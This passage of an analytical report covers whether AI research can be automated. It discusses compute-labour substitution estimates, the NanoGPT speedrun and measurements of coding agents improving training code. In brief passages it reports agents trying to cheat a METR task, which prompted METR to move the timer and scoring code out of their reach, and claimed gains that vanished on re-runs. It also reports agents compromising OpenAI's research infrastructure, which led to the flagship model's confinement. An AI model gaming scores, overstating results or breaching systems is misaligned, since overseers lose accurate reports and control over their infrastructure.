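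The two estimates mostly hold when the sample or method changes. The figures in brackets are standard errors that account for data errors, except in the last row.

| Version of the regression | σ, counting total research compute | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
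| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for frontier-scale experiments. For total compute, the different price calculation lowers σ from 2.58 (substitutes) to 0.89 (complements), and the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to exclude 1, the threshold between the two.

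The method has other weaknesses, some of which the paper lists. It assumes that developers can freely adjust how much labour and compute they buy, but good researchers are scarce and large buyers of chips may get discounts. It also doesn't account for better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research. If algorithms in the invented example had also become 100 times as efficient, effective compute per researcher would have risen 38,000-fold in response to a 1,000-fold change in its relative price, and the implied σ would be about 1.5 instead of 2.58.

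The regression also treats all researchers as identical. AI systems might think much faster than people, or eventually have better judgement about which experiments to run. Developers could not buy much of this extra speed or judgement between 2014 and 2024, so we can't tell from their purchases how well either would replace compute.

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know σ to determine whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI systems had taken over all research. If σ is above 1, this requires the usual condition that r, the return to research, exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as they accumulate, which they consider fairly implausible.

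### Fixed exponents for labour and compute

Many modellers avoid the problem by setting σ to 1 and choosing how much weight to give labour and compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives labour an exponent of 0.80 and compute 0.20. With these exponents, ten times the labour raises research effort 6.3-fold, while ten times the compute raises it 1.6-fold.

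Douglas and Verstyuk inferred the 0.20 from what each input is paid, as Cunningham and colleagues did, rather than by fitting it to AI progress. American research and development organisations pay their employees about 80 per cent of the value the organisations add, which leaves 20 per cent for capital. Douglas and Verstyuk then checked the exponent against several records of progress. AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two, a ratio of five to one, as an exponent of 0.20 would suggest.

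Their measures of what AI systems can do fit less well. An index they built from thousands of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. They attribute the poorer fit to growth in AI's share of all computing. Their compute series covers investment in computers of every kind across the United States and assumes that AI's share stayed constant. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equalled 3 per cent of that investment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

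Payroll shares at ordinary research organisations are also a poor guide to those at a frontier developer. If compute were a fifth of OpenAI's research costs in 2024, its $5 billion of R&D compute would imply a research payroll of $20 billion, but its revenue that year was about $3.7 billion. Unless OpenAI was allocating its spending very badly, compute's weight there is much higher than 0.20.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, weights labour and compute more evenly, as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour then raises research effort 3.5-fold, and ten times the compute raises it 2.8-fold. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate, compared with 1.25 under Douglas and Verstyuk's weights. The estimate of r for chess engines is below both thresholds.

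With either pair of weights, enough labour can replace any amount of compute, because setting σ = 1 assumes no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. That assumption may matter little if labour doubles, but it matters a great deal if labour grows a thousandfold.

Tadepalli instead takes a σ of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the economy and lets it vary between 0 and 0.83. In the simulations, uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress would accelerate on fixed chips, while uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent. Tadepalli says explicitly that the model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute. Compute in the model runs the AI researchers, and σ describes how well one research task can replace another, so the 2 per cent figure does not show that compute bottlenecks hardly matter.

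### Getting more out of the same chips

The production function doesn't show *how* labour would replace compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the views of five current and former researchers at leading AI companies on this. In March 2024, interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills as that employee but thinking 30 times as fast. Cognitive labour would rise 900-fold, while compute kept growing at its usual pace.

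Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labour would not speed up progress enormously. The researchers' guesses for the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal rate, and they stressed how unsure they were.

The range excludes few of the models above. With 900 times the labour, Greenblatt's weights give 42 times the research effort. If λ, the parallelisation exponent, is 0.5, progress would be 6.5 times as fast. The weights of Douglas and Verstyuk would make it 15 times as fast. Equal weights with σ = 0.5 would allow a doubling at most, even with λ = 1, and so fit only the bottom of the range. (The comparison is rough, because the guesses cover all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.)

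The researchers described several ways to learn more from the same chips, including choosing experiments better. One suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, like the value of Bing's website tests, and that abundant labour would let a company pick more of the most valuable ones. Another said that a "bug" can be an entire experiment that answers a misguided question, and expected a significant gain from avoiding those. A third was sceptical, saying that many people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become.

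More research labour can save compute by stopping failed experiments early. Suppose a full run takes 100 chip-hours, nine in ten runs fail, and a careful observer can recognise a failure a quarter of the way through. Ten experiments then take 100 + 9 × 25 = 325 chip-hours instead of 1,000, so the same chips can handle about three times as many experiments. AI agents could watch every run around the clock, which no human team can do. But they might also stop some methods that start slowly and would have succeeded if left to run.

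A company can also make its runs smaller. The interviewees said that programming time already costs more than compute in small experiments, so faster programming would let a company run many more of them. Large experiments would gain less, because teams remove most bugs at small scale first. We should therefore expect coding agents to add mainly small experiments. A company could run many times more experiments in total but about the same number of large ones, which take most of the compute.

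Some research needs little compute. One interviewee mentioned better prompts, fine-tuning (brief additional training for a particular use) and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The interviewee thought fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by chips.

These are good reasons to think that a large increase in labour would help even with fixed compute. They are weaker evidence against a ceiling, because most of the gains can happen only once. In the example of early stopping, even if every experiment failed, the same chips could run at most four times as many experiments. Similarly, fixing bugs saves no more compute once a laboratory's experiments have none. Labour could keep replacing compute without limit only if researchers kept finding new savings after these ran out.

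### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

Smaller runs are the only item on the list that could save a great deal of compute, because a run can be a thousand or a million times smaller than a frontier training run. Whitfill and Wu account for this possibility with a constant that multiplies their count of frontier-scale experiments. If a laboratory can extrapolate perfectly from runs a thousandth of the full size, the constant is 1,000. A fixed constant does not affect their estimate of σ. But if AI researchers steadily got better at extrapolating, the constant would rise, with the same effect as adding chips.

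The objection is that some methods can't be properly tested on small models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2. The same may be true of training a model to use tools or reason in steps, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can learn either. The Transformer's growing advantage over older designs is a related difficulty, though a series of small runs did reveal that trend.

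On this view, the huge growth in compute since 2012 is weak evidence about whether labour can replace compute, because laboratories can run far more operations per researcher than they used to, but perhaps no more frontier-scale experiments.

Many results evidently carry over across a very large range of scale, even if some important ones do not. Developers still use the Transformer, which dates from 2017, and mixture-of-experts designs, which are older still, though both were discovered when frontier models were much smaller. The strict view that only experiments near the current frontier are informative wrongly implies that such discoveries should be worthless today.

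A developer could also stop enlarging its models. If it aimed for a training run a tenth the size, the same research compute would allow ten times as many experiments at the full scale of that run. It would give up the capability gained from tenfold more training compute, which is worth about two years of algorithmic progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. A developer whose AI researchers could make up those two years quickly would benefit overall, although one with competitors close behind might not take the risk.

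### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The production function describes a single moment. It shows what a laboratory can do this month with this month's labour and compute, whereas the Jones law describes how discoveries change the work that follows. One can put the production function inside the Jones law and let better algorithms stretch both inputs:

growth rate of A = θ · F(A^a · K, A^b · L)^λ · A^(−β)

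F is the production function, K is a fixed stock of chips for experiments, and L is the AI labour that a separate fixed stock of chips could supply at the start. The exponents a and b set how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for an AI researcher's work, respectively.

Suppose both exponents are 1, so that doubling an algorithm's efficiency halves the compute needed for both experiments and AI labour. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A, and progress accelerates under the same condition as before, that r exceeds 1. This holds for any value of σ, even if the inputs are perfect complements, because neither becomes scarce relative to the other.

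If experiments get cheaper more slowly than AI labour, σ matters again. With σ below 1, experiments limit progress in the long run, and r has to exceed 1/a, which is 2 if a is 0.5, for example. The two rates could easily differ, because experiments consist largely of training models while AI researchers work by running them, and an advance in training need not help with running, or vice versa.

Whether *a* is above zero depends on the same question about the frontier. In the frontier-scale version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run, because they improve research compute and training compute in equal proportion. If the laboratory uses each gain to train a more capable model, its experiments need more capable models too. The gain frees up compute only if the laboratory keeps its target fixed, for example by using half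 the compute to train a model as capable as last year's.

### Using more researchers at once

Even with unlimited compute, a million AI researchers might not be much more useful than a hundred thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models represent this poorly. In the Jones law, every doubling of research effort raises the rate of progress by the same percentage, even if λ is below 1, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

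Trammell finds this implausible, and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over, and some of those steps have to wait for others.

AI experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, because many of the computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. If an informative experiment takes a week, a laboratory can learn from at most 52 in succession each year. With a thousand times as many chips, it could run a thousand such sequences in parallel, but each experiment would still take a week. Smaller experiments and faster chips would shorten the wait.

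Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. AI systems doing research have some advantages here, since new copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and can share code and logs immediately. But copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

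The proposed fix is to add another limit to the models, so that useful research effort equals the scarcer of the raw inputs and the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example. Parallelization technology has to improve like any other technology, and improving it is itself research.

Once AI systems do all the research, the outcome depends on how quickly the ability to use parallel effort improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit on parallel effort never binds and the conventional results hold. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

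Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates of λ and r come from a period when the limit on parallel work hardly mattered, so they can't be used to locate that limit. Because the additional limit can only make acceleration harder, a high estimate of r would no longer be enough to establish acceleration, though a low one would still count against it.

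The argument doesn't establish how close today's laboratories are to the limit, and Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied the question. A test would have to distinguish the losses caused by working in parallel from the problem's growing difficulty. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same fixed period to work on the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently. This could show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

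## The NanoGPT speedrun and automated search for training improvements

The task that Trammell suggests for measuring groups of agents comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on fixed hardware. Each record starts from the published code of the last one, so gains accumulate as they do in Stockfish. Since late 2025, some of the credited contributors have been AI agents.

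The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) require entrants to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to an average loss of 3.28 or less on text it has not seen. Entrants can change the model, the optimiser or the code, but not the training text. Because the loss varies from run to run, they must also submit enough runs to show that the result was not due to luck. The repository holds the code for each record but no list of failed attempts, so readers can't tell from it how many experiments a record took, as they can with Fishtest.

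### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

The contest began in May 2024 with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes to train a model that matched the smallest version of GPT-2. In June 2026, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reported that the company's automated research system had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Training had become about 35 times as fast in two years.

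| Period | New records | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 20 | 45 to 2.93 minutes | 13% |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 56 | 3.00 to 1.43 minutes | 1.3% |

(The organisers changed the timing rules between the two periods, which added a few seconds.)

The average cut in training time per record shrank tenfold, but records differ in how many changes they include. One record from October 2024 combined four changes and cut the time by 32 per cent. If its contributors had submitted the changes separately, there would have been more records with smaller cuts.

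The records were also unevenly spaced. Four months passed between the second record and the third, and then 19 records came in less than four months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time then stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and fell by a fifth over the next quarter. An observer in June 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the good ideas had run out.

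### Where the improvements came from

In April 2026 a researcher at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, sorted the first 77 records into four levels by how non-obvious their ideas were, with the help of a coding agent. Updating a software library or changing a single setting counted as shallow, and an adaptation that took expertise counted as moderate. A deep record needed a novel idea or an unexpected borrowing from another field. The top level, breakthrough, was for new research that others had widely adopted, such as Muon, an optimiser that cut the time by 21 per cent in October 2024. Developers have since used Muon to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

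The shallow and moderate records together made training 21 times as fast, out of a total speedup of 31 times at that point. Since the gains multiply, the deeper records contributed a factor of only about 1.5. One shallow record cut training time by 30 per cent by switching to a newly released library for computing attention. The library was sophisticated, but its developers had done that work outside the speedrun.

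METR also classified each idea by origin. Ideas imported unchanged from papers and libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas 3-fold, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, came from an invention, compared with a third of the later records. Entrants first used known techniques and then had to find their own, so the early records are a poor guide to how much progress their own experiments produced.

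Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. A different team built each system for this kind of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) puts the gains from two of these records at about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Another of the four systems found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

METR graded none of the four records as deep, but it also found them similar to a random sample of recent human records, so four are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. The official history omits how many failures came before each success, how much compute the agents used, and how closely a person directed them.

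### What another 1 per cent costs

In July 2026 METR tried to estimate the missing input, the number of hours people had put into the speedrun. It interviewed two contributors who between them had worked on 25 of the 82 records up to April. The two estimated that six of their records, which together cut the time by 9.8 per cent, had taken about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1 per cent. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed. One contributor spent three days over Christmas trying about 30 ideas, and the one that worked gave a gain of 3.1 per cent.

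For the remaining records, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours from the code and related discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. The result for records since January 2025 was about 16 hours per 1 per cent. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 and calls highly uncertain.

This cost hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Under the Jones law, that would put the difficulty exponent β near zero over this range, compared with 0.48 for Stockfish. METR doubts the cost would stay flat over a wider range.

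There are reasons to doubt it even here. Claude's estimates match the contributors' only weakly, and it guessed about 7 hours for one record that took 40. The two contributors also said the remaining ideas had become harder to find, but their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. They were therefore getting more research done per hour by the end, so a flat number of hours per record would hide some of the growing difficulty.

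METR estimates that before January 2025, each 1 per cent improvement cost only about $200. Much of the twelvefold rise since then comes from entrants inventing their own ideas instead of borrowing ones that others had paid to develop, so the rise is weaker evidence of a steep β than it looks.

Computing was a minor expense. Each of the two contributors had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on it across all their records, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Researchers at AI companies, by contrast, described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

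### Where the cost curves cross

METR wanted to know how much human progress costs so that it could compare agents with people on the same budget. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. People would achieve more than the agent on a larger budget and less on a smaller one.

As an invented example, suppose people gain 1 per cent for every $2,500 they spend, while an agent that has spent x dollars has gained 2 × (1 − e^(−x/2000)) per cent. The agent gains faster than people at first, but its total gain can never exceed 2 per cent.

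| Budget | Gain from the agent | Gain from people |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.79% | 0.40% |
| $2,000 | 1.26% | 0.80% |
| $4,460 | 1.78% | 1.78% |
| $10,000 | 1.99% | 4.00% |

The curves cross at about $4,460, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A buyer who could use both would stop paying for the agent sooner, at about $1,830, because beyond that point an extra dollar achieves more when spent on people. Halving the agent's running cost would raise its horizon only to about $4,970. The horizon can't exceed $5,000 however little the agent costs, because people could achieve the agent's maximum of 2 per cent for that amount.

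METR then ran six AI models as agents, each starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100 chips, up to five days, and up to $10,000 to cover both the model and its experiments. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR put the timer and the scoring code out of their reach. It later re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times.

The claimed progress for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs. The other four models made real gains, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, improving training time by about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1 per cent. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, people could have achieved a 4 per cent improvement with $10,000.

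The horizons are much smaller than the budgets because most of the gains came early. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 per cent, and the rest of its budget added only about 0.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 produced some 650 variants of the program, mostly permutations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the changes as mostly adjustments to settings. The changes he rejected included one that stopped training part of the network once the loss came very close to the target.

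Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used their chips wastefully. As in the invented example, using the chips more efficiently would have helped less than one might expect, because the gains had nearly levelled off.

The assumed cost of human progress affects the horizon far more. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 per cent gain instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and if they needed only $1,000, it would be $120. The total gain of about 1.5 per cent, equivalent to one or two typical human records, is a more reliable result than any of the horizons.

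### Apples within reach

If an agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000, why not just run it ten times? Cunningham, who also worked on the estimates of r for language models, and Shetty, a colleague at METR, answer with a model of apple-picking. In their model, a robot picks low apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones.

In symbols, let s be the share of the possible improvements that agents can find. Let H and G be the amounts spent on people and agents, and let u and v be the rates at which each finds what is left. Then

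share of improvements still to be found = s · e^(−uH − vG) + (1 − s) · e^(−uH)

Spending on agents shrinks only the first term. Suppose that agents can find 30 of the 100 improvements left in a program, and that each run finds nine-tenths of those that remain within reach. The first run finds 27 and the second finds 2.7, and the total can never exceed 30 however many runs follow. A human team that can find any of the 100, and finds a tenth of whatever is left, would find 10 if it started before the agents' first run and 7.3 if it started after.

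Human effort therefore still produces proportional progress, and the agents add a one-off gain. When a better model arrives, s rises and another burst of progress follows. Total progress could still look smooth, because developers release models often and people also use AI to speed up their own work.

The difficulty of the next improvement depends on how much the earlier ones achieved, as in the Jones law, but also on who made them. An agent should find plenty to improve in a program that only people have worked on, but little in an equally fast program that another agent has already worked on. METR's starting point already contained some work by agents, which may have lowered the horizons.

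From a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in early 2026 could contribute up to a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same essay they say a month. METR's later result for Opus 4.8 is equivalent to 22 hours of work at METR's assumed wage.

The simple version of the model leaves out three things that could matter a good deal: one discovery can make others easier to find, researchers can learn where to look, and experiments may have to wait for chips.

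### Automated searches that logged their attempts

The best-known automated search is Karpathy's *autoresearch*. In March 2026 he left an agent to improve the training of nanochat, his small open-source language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Each run took about five minutes on a single chip. The newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that when Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a larger model, it trained 11 per cent faster, reaching GPT-2's quality in 1.80 hours instead of 2.02. The agent had worked on models with 12 layers, and the larger model had 24.

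Because Karpathy tested the 20 changes together, the 11 per cent gain includes the effect of any overlap between them. But a 24-layer model is still tiny, so the test shows only that the gains hold after a modest increase in scale.

Many of the changes corrected oversights, such as a missing multiplier in the attention calculation and poorly chosen optimiser settings. Cunningham and Shetty also list changes of random seed among those that worked. Changing the seed doesn't improve the training method, so at least some of the 20 changes probably made the list by luck.

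The apple-picking model predicts that a second search by the same agent should find much less. Karpathy ran a second round, which cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, or about 8 per cent. But he had first told the agent to look through the NanoGPT speedrun for ideas, and it came back with changes to the model's design as well as more tuning. Because the agent had new human work to draw on, we can't tell from the second round what it would have found alone.

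The order of discoveries is clearer in *AutoScientists* (2026), where nine agents ran 75 experiments on a similar nanochat task and kept seven changes. The first change accounted for more than half of the total gain, and a later one for about a fortieth. The first change halved the amount of text processed before each update, which roughly doubled the number of updates that fit into the five minutes allowed for training. It is doubtful that this gain would carry over well to a run of several weeks.

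Success rates differ a lot between these searches. Karpathy's agent kept 3 per cent of its 700 changes, and *AutoScientists* kept 9 per cent. Garry's List reports that another of Karpathy's runs, on eight chips, kept 29 out of 276, or 11 per cent. As with Stockfish's patches, the rate depends heavily on the threshold for accepting a change.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a much larger search. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The agents worked on a newer track of the speedrun, which allows changes only to the optimiser, a few settings and the initial values, and scores entries by the number of training steps. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

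The agents' 2 per cent improvement on the human record over 10,000 runs understates what they did, because they also had to find or copy many of the improvements that separated the starting point from that record. The phases of the search are more informative than the total. In one phase, the agents had to show that every idea was new before testing it, and they failed to improve the baseline at all. Later, after people had set a new record, the agents combined and tuned the human methods and moved ahead again. Prime Intellect concludes that the agents needed new human records to keep improving.

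Both results are what one would expect from pickers with a limited reach. But the recovery also means that a human discovery can bring new improvements within an agent's reach, a possibility that Cunningham and Shetty mention and leave out of their equation. If people keep making such discoveries, agents may never run out of apples, though they would depend on people for the supply. (People also stepped in about 100 times during the search, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to pull them away from a single method, so it was not fully automatic.)

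### Newer models get more from each experiment

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the exercise with 18 models and 153 runs, this time without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports how far each model reduced the step count from a baseline of 3,290 towards the latest human record claim of 2,600.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Time taken | Share of the gap closed |
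|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

When Prime Intellect gave every model the same number of experiments instead of the same amount of time, Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead because they used their experiments better. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping, and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Many models also found that comparing two recipes on the same random seed removes most of the noise, which let them detect smaller gains with the same number of runs.

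These habits produce more progress per experiment without new ideas, as better screening does for a drug company. The paper *Prime Agent* (2026) describes how the model Kimi K3 ran about 90 screening experiments and validated 19 records. Each record is an average of eight runs, so the total was roughly 240 training runs. With the same software, Kimi K3's best result in the August trial was 2,930 steps, which had taken 10,000 runs to reach in May. The two searches had different rules and starting points, and the newer model may have learned some of the winning methods in training, but the gap is so wide that the number of runs alone seems nearly meaningless as a measure of progress.

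Fable 5 slowed down as the apple-picking model predicts, from 280 steps saved on the first day to an average of 37 a day over the following week. Its later progress still works out to about 90 steps saved for each doubling of the time spent. METR found a similar pattern in the newer models it tested, whose gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending. On such a curve, going from 1,000 experiments to 2,000 brings the same gain as going from 100 to 200, so gains are far from proportional to the number of experiments but have no fixed ceiling. Perhaps improvements don't divide cleanly into those an AI model can find and those it can't, and the harder ones just take it longer.

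None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, so the models may have remembered some of them rather than discovered them. In trial runs that started from an older record, METR had seen Opus 4.7 recall later improvements by name and apply them. It is also unclear how much of the ranking is luck. Two runs of the same model typically ended 54 steps apart after a day. The company usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, which favours lucky runs.

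Other tests give a lower estimate of what agents can do. In Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench*, from May 2026, coding agents recovered 9.3 per cent of the progress that people had made, and used most of their compute to tune settings. In June, however, Recursive cut the speedrun record by 2.8 per cent, an improvement that would cost about $7,000 in human labour at METR's rate. Recursive also made nanochat reach the same loss 1.3 times as fast.

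### What a 77-second target leaves out

Speedrun entrants work on a well-defined problem and can find out within minutes whether a change is an improvement. Researchers at an AI developer have to decide which problems are worth solving, and may need weeks to judge a change to a large model. The speedrun's rules also fix the training data, so entrants get no credit for cleaning text better, even though Patel and Han found that data had brought most of the progress in pretraining.

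We only partly know whether the methods work at larger scale. Jordan concedes that some probably don't, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. But when he scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. Muon has worked at much larger scales. A gain of half a per cent from adjusting a schedule to hit a loss of exactly 3.28 is far less likely to carry over to larger models.

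Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do worst at pretraining for frontier models, where testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do better on prompts and the software around a model, where they can try and score an idea cheaply.

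## OpenAI's experiment counts in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers rarely disclose how many experiments they run. OpenAI published some data on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how coding agents had changed its research. The number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year, and August's figure was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

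### What the count includes

OpenAI does not define an experiment or an active experimenter. The text of the post gives no absolute number or growth rate, so a reader can't tell whether August beat the previous record by 5 per cent or 500 per cent. The company also doesn't state how large the runs were, whether it counted runs that crashed, or whether it attributed runs launched by an agent to the researcher who started the agent.

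The average number of experiments per person can also move differently from the total. Suppose 100 people run ten experiments each, for a total of 1,000. If agents then make it easy for 50 newcomers to run four each, the total rises to 1,200 but the average falls from ten to eight. When people who run few experiments stop, the total can fall while the average rises.

The August record came amid disruptions to OpenAI's research. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs needed. Until 6 August, most of the reinforcement-learning compute for Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. (GPT-6 Astra is the flagship model that OpenAI released in September.) On 7 August the company confined Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips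 allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2 per cent and the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which left the total almost unchanged.

These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips. If an Astra-class run needs five chips and any other run needs one, 100 chips would have supported five Astra-class runs on 25 chips and 75 other runs on the rest, for a total of 80. After the shift, the company could run about 90 experiments, 12 per cent more, on slightly fewer chips. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anything like this contributed to the August record, but restrictions on a company's best model could plausibly raise its experiment count. Some of the runs in early August were also not meant to make a model more capable.

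### The growth in agent work

OpenAI has given much more precise figures for its agent use. The table shows the daily agent use of the median researcher and of a heavy user (the 90th percentile), valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers.

| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February | near $0 | not given |
| April | about $50 | not given |
| June | about $150 | not given |
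| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

The figures up to June are approximate readings of a chart that the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog. The September and October figures come from OpenAI's longer follow-up of 18 November, whose main title is also *Research acceleration*, and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Luke Emberson's article for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted trend lines to the spending data and found that spending had recently been doubling at about that rate.

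Dollar figures can rise because a newer model costs more, so a measure of time is also useful. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by one agent as an agent-workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

The number of experiments is unlikely to have grown elevenfold too, because experiments need chips. OpenAI says its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, and calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If its compute budget tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, while staff grew 2.3-fold, compute per person rose by about 30 per cent. That could be enough for a record without help from agents, although part of the budget goes to serving users.

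Agents also do some parts of experimental work better than others. OpenAI estimates that they succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of cases where researchers asked them to monitor a training run, but in only 35 per cent of cases where they were asked to launch one. The company says of its measures of activity that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics".

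### A slightly faster capability score

According to the November report, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's own trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year.

The two rates come from different sets of tests, as TechRadar points out, and OpenAI wrote some of the tests in its set. OpenAI's models also score higher on the company's version than on the original, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This advantage would raise the rate of improvement only if it grew over time, but the difference between the two rates, 2.4 points a year, is small enough for that to matter.

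Even if the difference is real, it may not come from better algorithms. Under the rule Cunningham and colleagues used, a tenfold increase in either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the score. The compute growth rates in the table below are assumptions, since OpenAI does not publish its actual rates.

| Points gained per year | Assumed growth in training compute | Points from compute | Points left over | Implied growth in algorithmic efficiency |
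|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4-fold | 9.0 | 5.0 | 2.1-fold |
| 16.4 | 4-fold | 9.0 | 7.4 | 3.1-fold |
| 16.4 | 5.8-fold | 11.4 | 5.0 | 2.1-fold |

The second and third rows have the same score, but algorithmic progress has sped up a great deal in the second and not at all in the third, where the developer just bought more chips.

Knowing the size of the main training run wouldn't be enough either, because developers also spend compute on later stages of training and on letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an estimate by Epoch AI that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and explained that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. An analyst who counted only pretraining would credit algorithms with the whole improvement, including the part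 that came from extra compute in the later stages.

### Pachocki's series of losses

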